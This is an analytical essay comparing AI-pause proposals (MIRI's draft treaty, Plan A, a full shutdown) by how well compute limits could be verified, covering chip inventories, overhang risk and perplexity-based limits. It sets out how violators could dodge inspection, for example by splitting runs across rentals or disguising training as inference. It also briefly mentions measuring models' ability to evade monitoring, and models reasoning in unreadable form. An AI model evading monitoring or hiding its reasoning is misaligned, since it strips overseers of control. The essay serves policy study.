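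MIRI thought in 2025 that the best models might already be close to dangerous abilities. Companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI had announced a plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If many people had such a system, inspectors would find it harder to enforce a ban on research. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away, where the right decision is to brake hard.

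A higher limit, however, would be easier to enforce. Inspectors would notice 100,000 chips doing a run of 10^26 FLOP much more easily than 1,000 chips doing a run of 10^24, which would cost only about a million dollars. MIRI decided not to give this much weight. It was cautious about what a permitted model might do and chose a low limit, which makes violations cheap and hard to detect.

Critics of the draft have argued that a threshold of sixteen chips is far too strict. At 50% utilisation, sixteen H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe. Even if methods became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years, so the critics concluded that governments could safely leave clusters of that size alone.

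A member of the MIRI team replied that most of the disagreement comes from the choice of training limit. Sixty-four H100s at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. The allowance for better methods is also small for a 50-year period, since a threefold gain each year would use it up in about two years. But the critics' arithmetic shows how much the permitted cluster size depends on the training limit. If the ban should start at 10^27 FLOP, an unregistered cluster could have 16,000 H100s and still need two years to reach it.

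### Plan A and a complete stop

Under Plan A, the United States and China would first declare their computing infrastructure and halt new training, probably by letting chips do only inference. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that training would resume, after long negotiations, under a rule called "Total Research Transparency". Frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but would keep the parameters private so that a secret project couldn't use them.

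The initial halt needs no FLOP threshold, but it needs a nearly complete inventory of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to inspected sites. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

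If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% is 750,000, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in about 39 days at 40% utilisation. The plan's defence is that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That may be true after training resumes, but the open projects make no progress during the initial halt. The plan is therefore most vulnerable to errors in the chip inventory during its first phase, when inspectors have had the least time to compile it.

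The AI Futures Project calls a complete and lasting halt Plan S. It is sympathetic to the idea but expects that even a well-run version would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that a longer halt would give secret projects more time to succeed. It says people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal would be stable and that building more capable AI early on would add little to safety. In its favourite version of Plan S, the halt ends after several years, which makes the two plans similar.

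A country could also start by pausing training domestically. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could, with essentially no preparation, require companies to use all their compute to run inference for outside customers. Auditors would then only have to check that nothing else was running.

### What each omission does

The next table roughly rates how each proposal would fare if the parties left something out of the count. "Fails" means somebody could violate the agreement with little risk of inspectors noticing. "Shorter" means the agreement would hold for less time, delay progress less or give less warning of a violation. "Costlier" means inspectors could make up for the gap with extra work.

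| Proposal | Idle chips | Rented chips | Post-training | Algorithmic gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Fails | Costlier | Fails | Shorter |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Fails | Fails | Fails | Shorter |
| *A Narrow Path* | Shorter | Costlier | Costlier | Shorter |
| Aguirre | Shorter | Costlier | Fails | Shorter |
| Research-compute cap | Shorter | Fails | Fails | Shorter |
| Plan A's initial halt | Shorter | Little effect | Fails | Shorter |
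| Complete shutdown | Shorter | Little effect | Little effect | Shorter |

To finish a forbidden run within a year, a violator would need about 80 H100s under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 800 under 10^25 and 80,000 under 10^27. If idle chips are not counted, an owner could take 80 or 800 from a warehouse and run them in an ordinary building. Running 80,000 would be conspicuous, so other states might still get a warning. A breach of MIRI's limit would not necessarily be dangerous, since dozens of existing models took more compute, but inspectors could no longer confirm that the limit was being followed.

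A company could meet a cap on research's share of its compute by buying idle chips instead of cutting research, but it might need a lot of them. If it uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research and the cap is 15%, it would have to buy 3.4 idle chips for every chip it already owns to avoid cutting any research. Few companies could afford that, though smaller purchases would still let them cut research by less.

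**Rented chips.** In the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal, supervision begins at a hundredth of the banned amount of compute. To avoid supervision altogether, a developer would have to divide a forbidden run into more than a hundred jobs, which would give inspectors looking for related jobs many chances to find a link. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a single ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, which a developer could evade by dividing a run between two rentals, so their proposal depends on the identity checks it includes for cloud customers. A research cap would fail because a company could rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of its disclosure. Who rents the chips hardly matters when inspectors control every site, as in Plan A or a complete shutdown.

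**Post-training.** If a limit on training runs left out post-training, developers could keep improving finished models indefinitely. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to prevent this. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* instead requires a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little compute it takes. Regulators would then have to judge whether a model had improved, rather than count operations. Neither Aguirre nor Al Ramiah and colleagues set a separate limit, so their proposals restrict post-training only if it counts towards the total.

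Plan A's initial halt does not require measuring total training compute, but it does require distinguishing training from inference. If a company could pass off reinforcement learning as serving customers, the halt would stop pre-training, but the company could keep improving its existing models.

**Algorithmic gains.** Ignoring algorithmic gains would not make any of the proposals fail immediately. The three proposals with two training thresholds all set them a factor of 100 apart. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run too small to be supervised could match the smallest run banned today after 4.2 years under all three. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise their ceiling whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

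Even a complete shutdown of AI chips would become less effective as training methods improved, because people could still train models on ordinary devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If methods became three times as efficient each year, 0.2–0.4% would be enough to train the same model after three years, though that would still be a great many devices to enlist in secret.

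A complete shutdown therefore depends least on how anyone counts operations. Inspectors don't need to define a run, add up rentals or recognise reinforcement learning, because any use of an AI chip breaks the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutdown reliable even when all other monitoring leaves doubts, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But someone still has to find the chips, and everyone would lose the AI services that run on them. The other proposals avoid that loss but require harder accounting.

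### The overhang argument

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would make AI more dangerous by letting chips and methods accumulate. When the pause ended, developers would use them all at once, and people would have less time to respond than if progress had been steady.

*Cruxes for overhang* points out that a jump can happen only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and if developers can then catch up with where they would have been without it. They probably couldn't catch up completely. Developers learn from each large run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better after one of 10^27 the year before. A pause would also reduce the revenue and investment that pay for larger runs. If developers couldn't catch up at all, progress would resume at its old rate, and a three-year pause would delay everything by three years.

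The table shows the largest jump that might follow a three-year pause, assuming that the stock of chips would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year and that methods would improve threefold a year.

| What the agreement limits | Growth in chips | Gain from methods | Possible jump in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 18-fold | 27-fold | 475-fold |
| Training runs and chip production | None | 27-fold | 27-fold |
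| Training runs and research | 18-fold | None | 18-fold |
| All of these | None | None | None |

At the same rates, developers would have made a 475-fold gain in three years without any pause. The overhang affects the timing of the gain. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that time is especially valuable for safety research when models are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study models that resemble the dangerous ones. A delay followed by a jump would waste some of that time.

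The argument that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in training compute when it ends is strongest against a cap on training runs alone. Companies could keep buying chips and testing methods in small experiments, then start a huge run when the cap expired. A cap that rises gradually would avoid this, provided nobody breaks it. The argument is much weaker against a cap on chip production, because developers can't use chips that haven't been made. They would still improve their methods, though, and methods are easier than chips to steal or copy.

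Limiting research while compute keeps growing would make an intelligence explosion faster if the agreement collapsed. Plan A would ban dangerous methods from about 2030 while total compute grew roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought calculates that if the deal collapsed, an explosion that would have lasted a year without this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The banned methods would also be public, so a violator could start using them at once.

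A commenter on the Forethought essay objects that more chips can't speed up everything. If researchers must wait a week for the result of an experiment, more chips won't shorten the wait. This makes the one-day figure hard to believe, but an explosion several times faster than one lasting a year would still leave governments little time.

Plan A's safeguard is the threat to destroy a violator's chips. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, each within reach of the other's forces. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because both countries would lose their chips, and perhaps the factories and robots needed to replace them. In a nuclear standoff, peace lasts as long as neither side attacks, but a country that broke Plan A would win if neither side attacked.

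Forethought leans towards holding hardware steady and letting software advance slowly, though it isn't sure which approach is safer. Holding hardware steady would leave fewer chips available if the agreement collapsed, and governments could add chips later but would struggle to scrap valuable ones. However, advancing software could favour smaller models that reason in a form people can't read, which are probably less safe than large models that reason in readable text. Secret projects could also steal the better software.

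How much the overhang matters also depends on the risk without a pause. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster adds little danger. But if the original risk was 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, a deal that led to a huge stock of chips and then collapsed could be much worse than no deal. As written, the MIRI draft has the smallest overhang, because it limits training runs and research and lets the parties cap chip production. But it leaves existing chips in place, so if the agreement ended suddenly, training runs as large as the biggest ones before the pause could start immediately.

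### Perplexity as an alternative

Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores since GPT-3.5 along with the November 2026 proposal to limit AI by perplexity. OpenAI measures them after pre-training and before any post-training. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a test set of OpenAI's private code, and that models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

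Altman and Brockman built on this on 30 November. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But Kaplan thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which are summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can change it by changing the training data or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push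 developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The report reproduces some of Kaplan's evidence. The last column gives each model's score on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability, with index scores rising from 130 to 140, even though their loss was almost the same.

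Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes a similar point from OpenAI's graph. Pre-training hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning models. Pre-training then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a useful measure, and quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who thinks it is "directionally much better than just compute". Much of the recent speed-up has come from using compute more efficiently, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

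Measuring perplexity could replace some estimates of algorithmic gains, at least for pre-training, but it wouldn't replace counting compute. A limit on perplexity would not restrict reinforcement learning, so the parties would need another rule for it. The obvious candidates are a limit on post-training compute, which would require counting compute where the count is least reliable, and a test of the finished model, which may come too late.

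Comparing countries would be harder still. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' scores fall but not the scores themselves. A treaty would need a shared test that no developer had seen. Kaplan suggests putting outside evaluators in the laboratories and using several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would not cover a secret project, which other governments would still have to detect through its chips.

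Compute measurements and capability tests work better together. Lifland and colleagues would use capability tests to adjust how much compute companies must devote to outside customers and safety. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests as the trigger for a pause because a test can't reveal a danger nobody has thought of. They would, however, use tests to decide when to lower a compute limit.

Another approach is to set the limit by breakout time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly choose a combination of permitted models and chips that kept each of them two or three years away from a dangerous model. If better models or methods leaked, they would lower the chip limit. To calculate breakout time, they would need both a measure of capability and a count of chips.

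Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly, with outside assessors enforcing a maximum such as a 1% existential risk per month. This would let companies choose the safest way to make progress without counting every operation. But 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, and two competent assessors could easily disagree by more than that.

### Objections that better counting can't answer

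Some objections to a pause depend on how compute is counted and verified. An American official who expects China to cheat might accept an agreement if inspectors could reliably find hidden chips. Someone who fears that a halt would close data centres might accept one if inspectors could verify that the centres were running only inference.

Some objections to a pause would remain even if compute were counted perfectly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing scientific discovery, new medical treatments and defence against cyberattacks. Someone who gives those benefits enough weight could accept limits on particular dangers and still reject a general halt, because even a perfectly verified halt would delay the benefits.

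The American government objects partly because it wants American laboratories to keep their lead. A reliable count would only make it more certain that they were giving up that lead. Forethought, though sympathetic to Plan A, shares part of this worry. The plan would let China nearly catch up in compute and learn the best algorithms, which would put it in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed and a race began.

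Another commenter on the Forethought essay argues that current language models learn deep new skills too slowly to set off an intelligence explosion, the danger that a pause is meant to prevent. The commenter still worries about the growing stock of chips, which some future method might use, and would rather governments dealt with the chips than with today's models. On this view, governments should limit the amount of hardware in the world, and the FLOP in any particular training run hardly matters.
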